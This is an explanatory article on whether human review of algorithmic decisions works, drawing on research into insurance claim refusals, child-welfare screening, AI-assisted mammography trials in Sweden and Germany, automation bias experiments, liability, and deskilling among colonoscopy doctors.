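Ben Green, whose research Doctorow relies on, thinks such rules can do harm even when organisations obey them. In his 2022 paper he examined 41 policies on government algorithms from around the world. Some prohibit decisions made solely by machine, some stress that officials may depart from the machine's advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can spot the algorithm's mistakes, and Green argues that the evidence mostly contradicts this.

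He also argues that a government can use the promise of human review to win over people who would otherwise oppose a questionable algorithm. If the official assigned to review every result can't do so effectively, the public gets a faulty system along with false reassurance. On this view, Article 14's requirement that reviewers stay aware of automation bias is close to useless, because telling people about the bias does not stop it.

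Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the system.

One reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. "Humans in the Loop", by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price, lists several others, including slowing a process down, giving reasons for a decision, and treating the person affected with dignity. A benefits claimant may want to explain herself to a person, even one who rarely overrules the computer. These reasons support human involvement in hearings and appeals, but they are a weak defense of PxDx, because a doctor who never opens the file doesn't slow the refusal much, can't explain it and doesn't treat the patient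 with dignity.

Another reply is that Green's remedy might leave people with less protection in practice. His proposal relies on democratic approval of the software that public agencies use, and Cigna, a private insurer, has no electorate to give that approval. If lawmakers dropped the requirement for a doctor's decision before they had something better, the patients suing Cigna and UnitedHealth would lose their best argument. Both cases depend on a promise that humans would decide, which a court can enforce even if it has been badly kept. Green could answer that the same promise helped make automated refusals look respectable for years before anyone sued. Both effects are probably real, and which one is larger depends on how often anyone checks that the promise is being kept.

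### Do officials correct the algorithm's mistakes?

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff answer calls about suspected child abuse and decide which families to investigate. A computer gives them a score for each child's risk. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong, and nobody had told the staff. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow the computer's recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's permission to override it. A later study found that the staff's decisions also narrowed the gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children, from the 20 percentage points that the algorithm alone would have produced to nine.

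These workers had spoken to the caller, so they had information the algorithm lacked. Former Cigna doctors, by contrast, complained that claims sent for refusal came without basic facts such as the patient's sex. Even an alert reviewer can't check the machine's conclusion if that is all they see.

From 2014, Poland's job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three groups, based on an interview with a clerk. The group determined what help a person could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases in 2014. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors, and that some trusted the computer to be objective. Poland scrapped the system in 2019 after its constitutional court ruled against part of it.

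London's police did somewhat better in trials of live facial recognition. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched six trials and counted 42 matches between passers-by and a list of wanted people. Officers dismissed 16 as implausible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 had been wrongly matched. If all 16 dismissed matches were also wrong, the officers caught 16 of at least 30 errors, or about half. Their review helped those 16 people, but it is weak protection for anyone the software confuses with a suspect.

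People can also overrule a machine too readily. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Automation bias also isn't inevitable. In experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people, including civil servants, were no more inclined to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert.

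Together, these studies support a narrower claim than Green's. Officials can correct an algorithm when they have their own source of information, enough time and no reason to fear disagreeing, but a law that only requires them to be present doesn't guarantee any of these conditions.

### What a regulator could measure

Regulators could check whether reviews are real using records that most claims software already keeps. The easiest figures to collect are how long a reviewer spends on each case and how often they open the file. Someone without medical expertise can tell that an average of 1.2 seconds is too short for a real review. A longer time is less conclusive, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else, so review times are more useful for exposing sham reviews than for certifying good ones.

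The share of decisions that reviewers overturn is a more tempting measure, and a more misleading one. Suppose a machine is wrong in 5% of cases. One reviewer catches 80% of its errors and wrongly overturns 1% of its correct decisions. Another catches only 10% of the errors and wrongly overturns 4.7% of the correct decisions. Both overturn about 5% of all cases, but the first leaves about 2% of the final decisions wrong, while the second leaves about 9% wrong, which is worse than the machine alone. A regulator who rewarded a high override rate would get more overrides, but not necessarily better ones. A rate near zero, as in Poland, is a reason to look closer, because the machine could be excellent or the clerks could be afraid to overrule it.

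To tell these reviewers apart, a regulator has to know the right answer in some cases. It could have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals, as the inspector general did for Medicare. This would catch mistakes that patients never appeal. If the auditors also look at what the software first recommended, they can see which errors the reviewer caught and which the reviewer introduced. These audits are expensive because the auditors have to do the careful work that the insurer avoided.

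Planting errors is cheaper per case. Airport X-ray machines already insert fake weapons into images of real luggage and record whether the screener notices. An insurer could also plant claims that its software has flagged for refusal but that independent doctors agree should be paid, and withdraw them before any letter goes out. If reviewers caught 80 of 100 planted claims, the true catch rate would probably lie between about 72% and 88%, which is precise enough to judge a department. With only 20 planted claims per doctor, the margin would be about 18 points either way, too wide to rank individuals fairly.

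Planted errors may improve the review as well as measure it, because laboratory work on attention suggests that people find a larger share of targets when targets are more common. But staff may learn to recognise planted errors, and testing reviewers on known kinds of error reveals little about how well they would catch new ones. A regulator would also need to count false alarms, or reviewers could score perfectly by rejecting everything the software proposes.

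Who is held responsible for the test results matters as much as the results themselves. If an insurer disciplined individual doctors over them but kept the quota, it would make scapegoats of those doctors, which has not happened in the Cigna case. A regulator could instead set a minimum catch rate for the whole department and require the insurer to pay claims automatically until the department reaches it. The insurer, which sets the pace of review, would then bear the cost of rushing it and could either hire more doctors or refuse fewer claims.

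## Radiologists and AI in breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening programmes can count many of their mistakes, whereas nobody outside the insurers knows how many wrong refusals their doctors approve. If a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, overlooks a dangerous tumour, it usually keeps growing until someone finds it, and a cancer registry records the diagnosis. Researchers have used such records to test AI on hundreds of thousands of women, and most of the results are better than you would expect from Doctorow's argument.

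### Doctorow's two hospitals

Radiology is Doctorow's most frequent example, and he told his Seattle audience that he had cancer himself. In his 2023 column, he argued that a radiologist should study each X-ray for as long as before, then check the AI's opinion and look again if the two differ. This would make radiology more accurate and more expensive. In Seattle, he said a radiologist who now reads about 100 X-rays a day would read 98, because the AI would send a few back for a second look. A radiologist who reads 100 X-rays in an eight-hour day has 288 seconds for each, so reading two fewer frees almost ten minutes.

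Cory Doctorow doesn't think anyone is selling AI that simply gives radiologists a second opinion. In the sales pitch he imagines, the hospital dismisses nine in ten radiologists, saves $20 million a year, and pays half of that to the AI company. The remaining radiologists approve the AI's diagnoses at high speed and take the blame for any tumour it misses. A radiologist who reads 100 images in an eight-hour day has 288 seconds for each, and doing the work of ten people would cut that to about 29 seconds.

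Doctorow told the story again in June 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *How to Think About AI*, with a hospital that spends $3 million a year on ten radiologists. In this version, the one radiologist who keeps their job clicks "OK" a hundred times a minute. At that rate they would finish the day's 1,000 images in ten minutes, so 29 seconds per image is a fairer version of his point. He also conceded that radiologists are in short supply and "have a lot of market power", and that some had told him they dictate how their hospitals use these tools. He is therefore describing the nine-tenths cut as something AI companies want to sell, not forecasting it.

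Whether 29 seconds is too short depends on the image. A screening mammogram usually consists of four X-rays, two of each breast, and nearly all screening mammograms are normal. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues assumed that a radiologist working without AI reads 50 mammograms an hour, or one every 72 seconds.

### One reader or two

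In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, because one alone misses more cancers. An older analysis that Lång and her colleagues cite estimated that the second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. That is a lot of work for a small gain. Fortune (2024) reported that Sweden had only about 70 breast radiologists for ten million people.

Lång, a radiologist at Lund University, led a randomised trial called MASAI to find out whether AI could take over some of this work. It ran at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. A computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups after their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the examinations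 that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the group's total.

The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were supposed to study the images before switching the marks on. When an examination was in roughly the top 1% for risk, they were told to recall the woman for further tests unless the AI was obviously wrong.

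The radiologists could also see from the scores which examinations were more likely to show cancer. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found cancer in one in 14 of the examinations that scored 10, but in only about one in 5,000 of those that scored 1 to 7. The baggage-screening experiments found that people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. Lång and her colleagues deliberately used the AI's scores to bias the radiologists, hoping they would be more suspicious of high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms over low-risk ones.

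### What the Swedish trial found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found, the false alarms and the workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the results on cancers that appeared between screenings.

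| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, the programme found 29% more cancers using 44% fewer readings, and it recalled only seven more healthy women.

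Cancers that appear between screenings, called interval cancers, are the most important test, because they tend to be aggressive and include the ones radiologists overlooked. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases" based on a fall from 93 to 82 interval cancers. A difference that small could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers wanted to show that the AI method would not increase these cancers by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded.

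Screening also found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening or never have caused any trouble. Finding a dangerous tumour two years sooner can save a life, but women with harmless tumours would be treated needlessly. Reassuringly, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue, and the mildest kind of non-invasive cancer did not increase. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion* that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the number of women treated unnecessarily.

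### Less work without more haste

These results contradict Doctorow's argument that cutting labour leads to hurried checking and a worse service for the public. The programme needed far less work from radiologists because it dropped the second reading for most women. The design did not require radiologists to do the remaining readings faster, although the researchers only counted the readings and did not time them.

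The program flagged 655 examinations as extra high risk. The radiologists overruled it about 400 times, recalling only 39% of the women flagged, even though their instructions favoured recall. If they had recalled all of them, the number of false alarms would have risen by about half.

The trial does not test other parts of the argument. A public programme with too few radiologists had no reason to dismiss any, and a cut of 44% is less than half the size of the one Doctorow imagines. The radiologists also knew which examinations were in the AI group, because they rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read. People may be more careful when they know that researchers will check their work. The radiologists were also experienced, with 14 of the 16 having spent more than five years in breast imaging. Only those with more than two years could read alone with the AI.

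Lång and colleagues warned that good results could later lead radiologists to rely too much on the AI. The trial showed no sign of this over its 20 months. The gain in cancers found grew from 20% at the interim analysis to 29% by the end, which Hernström and colleagues suggest may reflect growing familiarity with the system. Many Swedish regions have since begun to adopt the method. Their interval cancers over the next few years will be a harder test for over-reliance, because the radiologists will no longer be taking part in an experiment.

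### When radiologists choose the tool

A German study came closer to the kind of radiology Doctorow would like. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every examination, and each could choose whether to use the AI software for it, so they were working as centaurs.

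The software labelled the examinations it classified as clearly normal. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. With AI, the radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. These figures are statistically adjusted for the kinds of cases in which radiologists chose to use AI.

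The alert appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists accepted it in 1,077 cases. In 204 of those cases the woman had cancer, though the other radiologist might have found some of the tumours without the alert. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had labelled normal. The radiologists and the software made different mistakes, which is the main reason to use both.

The evidence is weaker than Sweden's because the study did not assign women at random. The radiologists used AI more often for examinations that the software classified as normal, and the correction may not remove every such difference. Two of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software. The rate of non-invasive cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the smaller rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance. Overtreatment is therefore a bigger worry here than in the Swedish results.

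The German study also timed the radiologists when they used the AI software. Their median time was 16 seconds for an examination labelled normal, 30 seconds for one without a label, and 99 seconds for one that the software rated highly suspicious. So a 29-second reading is ordinary in breast screening, though it would be reckless for a complicated scan. The researchers could not time the radiologists who worked without AI, so it is unclear whether the "normal" label made people hurry. Even if it did, radiologists who used the software found more cancers overall than those who worked without it.

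Studies in other countries found similar results. In Denmark, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, the detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and the reading workload dropped by a third. In Britain, researchers tested Google's system on 115,973 old mammograms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that using it as the second reader would have cut reading time by 32% and found 17.7% more cancers. But when the researchers later ran the system on new patients at 12 sites, without letting it affect their care, the results had shifted so much that they had to readjust the threshold at which it flagged a mammogram as suspicious. A hospital that buys such a system needs someone to watch for this kind of shift, and a radiologist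 who sees one case at a time may not notice it.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

Radiologists who use AI can perform well on average and still make bad decisions in the cases where the AI errs. Automation bias, or undue deference to the machine, matters only in those cases. In an experiment published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch, a radiologist in Cologne, and colleagues controlled the AI's errors to isolate these cases.

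Researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and place each one in a category on a standard scale of suspicion. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
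|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's advice was right, the three groups did about equally well. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to get the answer right, but they were still wrong more often than not. The least experienced were also the most likely to follow the AI when it exaggerated the danger, which in a clinic would mean unnecessary biopsies.

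The experiment shows how much the radiologists' answers depended on the quality of the advice, but not how well they would have done without any, because a suggestion accompanied every mammogram. Following the suggestions was sometimes reasonable. They were right in 38 of the 50 cases (76%), so a beginner who would get 60% right alone could do better by copying every one. However, that beginner would get the other 12 cases wrong. To avoid this, a radiologist needs to be able to tell good advice from bad, and experience evidently helps with that.

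A programme can reduce the danger by having radiologists form an opinion first. The German alert appeared only after radiologists had made up their minds, and the Swedish system hid its marks until the end of the reading but showed its score throughout. Warning people about the problem seems to help less. Sánchez describes a trial in which faulty AI advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works. This supports Ben Green's doubts about laws that rely on reviewers being aware of automation bias.

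### Why two opinions can be worse than one

If the AI and the radiologist make different mistakes, combining their opinions should be more accurate than relying on either one alone. The economist Nikhil Agarwal and his colleagues Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz tested this in 2023 with about 180 radiologists, who judged how likely chest X-rays were to show various problems. Depending on the case, the radiologists also saw the AI's estimate, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

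The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but showing them its estimates didn't make them more accurate on average. The estimates improved their accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was unsure. The clinical history did improve their judgments, much as child-welfare staff in Allegheny County corrected the computer's mistakes using information it lacked. The radiologists also took longer per case with the AI, so the hospital would have paid for the extra time without getting better diagnoses.

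Agarwal and his colleagues attribute this to two errors in reasoning. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although both estimates were based on the same image.

The second error matters because it can make a radiologist far too sure. Suppose 10% of patients have some problem, so the odds are one to nine. A faint shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by nine, which brings the chance to 50%. The AI then reports the same problem. If it has found separate evidence of equal strength, the odds rise ninefold again and the chance is 90%. But if it is responding to the same shadow, the chance is still 50%, even if the radiologist takes the AI's agreement as confirmation.

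Agarwal's radiologists trusted the AI too little, while Dratsch's made errors by following it. These findings are compatible because someone can give an AI half the weight its record justifies and still be misled when it is badly wrong. Dratsch's experiment also examined the AI's errors separately, whereas Agarwal's measured performance across good and bad advice together.

Agarwal and his colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly, a hospital should usually give each case to either the AI or a radiologist, not both. Other research supports part of this. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments from many fields and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to bring gains when the people were better than the AI and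 losses when the AI was better. In a trial of written medical cases that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

The screening results are more encouraging, perhaps because the programmes controlled when and how radiologists saw the AI's assessment. The Swedish programme also used the AI to divide up the work, which is partly what Agarwal recommends.

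### Leaving scans unread

A programme could take this division of labour further by letting the AI clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. In the Swedish trial's interim data, 30,464 of the 39,996 examinations in the AI group had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found only six cancers among them. At 72 seconds per examination, they spent about 100 hours on these for every cancer they found, compared with a little over four hours for examinations that scored 8 or 9.

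If nobody had read the 30,464 low-risk examinations, the number of readings would have been about 81% lower than in the control group, not far from Doctorow's nine-tenths. The programme would have found 238 cancers instead of 244, still well above the 203 in the control group. In a similar calculation for Germany, Eisemann and colleagues found that if the software had cleared the 57% of examinations it labelled normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher and the recall rate 15% lower than without AI.

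These are calculations on past data, not trials of unsupervised AI. Some women whose mammograms look normal have noticed a lump themselves, so a programme would need to send them to a doctor whatever the AI's score. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, warns in Smithsonian Magazine that even an AI that is better on average will make some mistakes a person would not. A software fault could affect thousands of women before anyone noticed, unless radiologists kept reading a random sample of the examinations the AI had cleared.

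Still, the calculations show a gap in Doctorow's argument. He assumes that a hospital that dismisses most of its radiologists will make the rest review every case in a fraction of the time. The hospital could instead stop showing them the easy cases and give them as long as they need for the hard ones. Radiologists would lose work, but the ones who stayed would not become reverse centaurs.

The Swedish programme kept a radiologist on every case partly for legal reasons. Lång and colleagues call the radiologist's final say "a practical approach to meeting established medicolegal requirements", and also credit it with keeping false alarms down. For low-risk cases, the legal reason is probably the stronger one. A radiologist who spends 100 hours on these cases finds one cancer, and is still the one who signed the result if they miss it. This part of the Swedish trial is the closest to the job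 Doctorow describes, although the programme as a whole did better than the old one.

### Jobs and pay

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Ten years later, Knowable Magazine reports that the number of radiologists is growing steadily and should rise by 26% or more over the next three decades. That is less than 1% a year, and any 30-year forecast is somewhat uncertain when AI is changing the field this quickly.

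The writer Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American radiologists earned an average of $520,000 a year, 48% more than in 2015, and that radiology was the country's second-best-paid medical specialty. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* cites a forecast that the shortfall will reach 40% by 2028.

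So far, hospitals have not carried out the dismissals in the sales pitch Doctorow describes. This counts against the premise that firms buy AI mainly to cut labour costs, at least in radiology, where many buyers want to get through more scans than their staff can manage. Screening programmes can use the time they save to cover posts they can't fill.

But high pay also increases the reward for replacing radiologists. At $520,000 each, the $20 million in Doctorow's example would pay for about 38 of them. Hospitals can't find enough radiologists, which protects the ones they have and gives them a say in how the AI works. If AI cleared most routine images without them, hospitals would need fewer radiologists, and those who remained might lose that influence. The trials don't guarantee that an employer would then give them 72 seconds for an image instead of 29.

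### Who answers for a missed cancer

Regulators still want a doctor to take responsibility. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve what the AI produces. In 2024, Fortune described liability for cancers missed with AI as unresolved. It predicted that radiologists would keep double-checking the AI to protect themselves, which would use up much of the time it was meant to save.

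In the United States, a patient who sues usually has to show that the radiologist failed to take reasonable care. A hospital normally has to pay for the negligence of its own employees, but many radiologists belong to independent practices, which makes it easier for the hospital to avoid liability. A quota of 1,000 images a day would be strong evidence against whoever set it. Doctorow's imagined salesman is therefore promising the hospital more protection than the radiologist's signature can provide, although the radiologist would probably still be a defendant.

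Courts have decided too few cases about AI and missed diagnoses to show a pattern, so researchers have turned to mock jurors. In an experiment published in 2025 by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues, more than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 50% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had missed it too, and 73% did when the AI had spotted it and the radiologist had disagreed. For lung cancer, the figures were 64% and 79%. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them more forgiving of a radiologist who had overruled it.

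In Sweden, a patient can get compensation from the regional health authorities' insurer for an avoidable injury, including a late diagnosis, without proving that a particular doctor was negligent. The radiologists in the Swedish trial therefore had less to fear from a lawsuit than American radiologists would, which may have made it easier for them to overrule the AI.

The companies that make the software may soon carry more of the risk in Europe. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules, which treat software as a product. A patient harmed by defective diagnostic software will be able to claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. But a missed tumour doesn't by itself prove the software was defective, since no system finds every cancer. A company can also point out that it sold a tool for radiologists to use with their own judgment.

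Fear of blame can also make screening worse. In the Swedish trial, radiologists decided about 400 times not to recall a woman whom the software had flagged as extra high risk. A radiologist worried about American juries might recall all of these women, because missed cancers lead to lawsuits far more often than false alarms do. Up to 400 more women would then have received a frightening letter and had further tests, though most of them did not have cancer.

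## Whether doctors detect fewer polyps after working with AI

The mammography trials measured how well radiologists work with AI, but not whether they get worse at working without it. Researchers have tested for this loss of skill in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. In Poland, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in fewer patients on days when the AI was off than they had before it was introduced. Studies in Japan and Norway found no such decline.

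### What the software does

The doctor pushes the tube to the far end of the large bowel and then draws it back slowly, watching the lining on a screen. The aim is to find and remove polyps, especially adenomas, the kind that can become cancer. Detection software analyses the live video and marks suspected polyps, as *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* explains. It usually draws a box around each one, and some systems also make a sound.

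The doctor steers the camera, sets the pace and can ignore any box, so the work is much closer to a centaur's than a reverse centaur's. The software can't mark a growth the camera never shows, such as one behind a fold.

The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after the examination, or to die of it. The rate counts patients rather than adenomas, so a doctor who finds one of a patient's four adenomas scores as well as one who finds all four.

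AI can raise the adenoma detection rate considerably. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, it rose from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. But many of the extra adenomas are tiny. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a 2026 trial at clinics that already had high rates, found that doctors with AI detected more small adenomas than doctors without it, but about as many advanced ones, which are more likely to become cancer. A September 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths.

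### The fall in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced detection software at the end of 2021. The clinics were in a trial that automatically switched the software on for some dates and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 procedures after the change to give doctors time to get used to the software.

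The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had worked for 27.6 years on average. Before AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). On the later days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%).

That means doctors found an adenoma in 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients (95% confidence interval 16 to 105). Most adenomas never become cancer, but those 60 people kept a growth that a doctor might have removed.

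The researchers also adjusted for patients' age and sex, which gave an odds ratio of 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). The odds are the chance that the doctor finds an adenoma divided by the chance that they don't. If the chance was originally 28.4%, an odds ratio of 0.69 lowers it to about 21.5%. The 95% interval corresponds to a chance between 17.4% and 26.1%, a loss of between two and 11 percentage points. If there were no real loss and only chance were at work, this result would be surprising.

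Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" in a commentary quoted by Healthcare in Europe. But the loss varied a lot between clinics, as these detection rates without AI show.

| Clinic | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

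Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* that the best performers declined the most. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could be regression to the mean. A clinic with an unusually high rate over three months probably benefited partly from luck, so its next rate will tend to be lower even if its doctors are just as skilled. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two clinics with low rates should then have improved, and they didn't. Without Clinic 3, though, the overall fall is 4.5 points instead of six, and chance could just about account for it.

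The fall was also concentrated among the five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. Software seems unlikely to affect men's and women's skills so differently, so the gap probably shows how much a few doctors can sway the total. On average, each doctor did only 34 of the later procedures.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, summarise another objection. Neither the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas did fall by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas stayed level at about six per 100 procedures, but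 they are so rare that the data are also compatible with a drop of almost half.

### What else changed that winter

On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the software arrived, Poland suspended its national bowel cancer screening programme. This let the clinics take more patients with symptoms or other medical reasons for a colonoscopy. These procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with and without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the extra work could have left doctors tired or hurried, causing them to miss more adenomas.

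That would be a failure caused by haste, which is a different premise of Doctorow's argument. But the count leaves out the screening examinations the clinics were no longer doing, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the count suggests. The time each doctor spent withdrawing the camera would show whether they were rushing, but the researchers had no record of it.

The clinics also took more people from their waiting lists in the later period. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas. More of them were men, who have more adenomas. The analysis adjusted for both age and sex, but grouped ages only as under 60 or 60 and over. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Sánchez adds that the season could have affected the results, since the first period fell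 mostly in autumn and the second in winter.

Results from the days with AI provide a partial check on this, because they come from the same doctors during the same winter. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 22.4% on days without AI and 28.4% before AI was introduced. If the extra work and new patients cut detection by six points every day, then the software added about three points and the doctors lost no skill. If conditions that winter made no difference, then lost skill cut detection by six points and the software made up about half of that. The figures fit both explanations equally well, and the truth could lie somewhere between them.

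Budzyń and colleagues argue that earlier trials often compared AI-assisted work with unaided work by doctors who were also using AI on other patients. If using AI had made those doctors less skilled or less vigilant, the comparison would overstate its benefit.

### Three years in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers then matched each patient examined with AI to a similar patient examined without it, which left 2,356 patients in each group.

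The researchers tracked performance over time with a running total that goes up when a doctor does better than expected and down when the doctor does worse. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived got better at working without it. Those with lower rates neither improved nor declined.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal that published the study, called this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. It contrasted the result with Poland, where it said the fall had been greatest among less experienced doctors, but this is a mistake because the Polish study included only experienced ones. The editorial acknowledged that the Japanese results came from a single centre and that the research team included people who developed the software.

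Doctors may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill. If practice and feedback raised a doctor's detection rate by five points and reliance on the software lowered it by two, the rate would still rise by three. To detect the loss, the researchers would have needed a comparison group of similar doctors who never used the software.

A letter in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths, so that they miss dangerous ones. In the Japanese data, doctors working without AI found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm or larger, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. If the letter's explanation is right, a doctor's adenoma detection rate could rise while patients became less safe.

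A difference that large in cancers is unlikely to be chance, but distraction isn't the only explanation. Cancers are usually bigger and easier to see than small polyps, so it would be surprising if a few boxes on the screen made doctors overlook half of them. The rooms without AI may have received sicker patients despite the matching. That would also weaken the reassuring conclusion, because doctors who see more disease can keep up their detection rate even if they have become less careful.

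### Before, during and after AI in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed at three Norwegian clinics in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study and counted as experienced. The other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

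The Norwegian researchers recorded how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Doctors can judge a polyp's size on the spot by comparing it with an instrument, without waiting for a laboratory to confirm that it is an adenoma. But doctors vary in how they estimate size, and the measure excludes polyps under 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
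| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' detection rate barely changed. The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3%, this range is compatible with a loss of up to about five percentage points or a gain of up to about two. The rate fell for three of the six doctors and rose for the other three.

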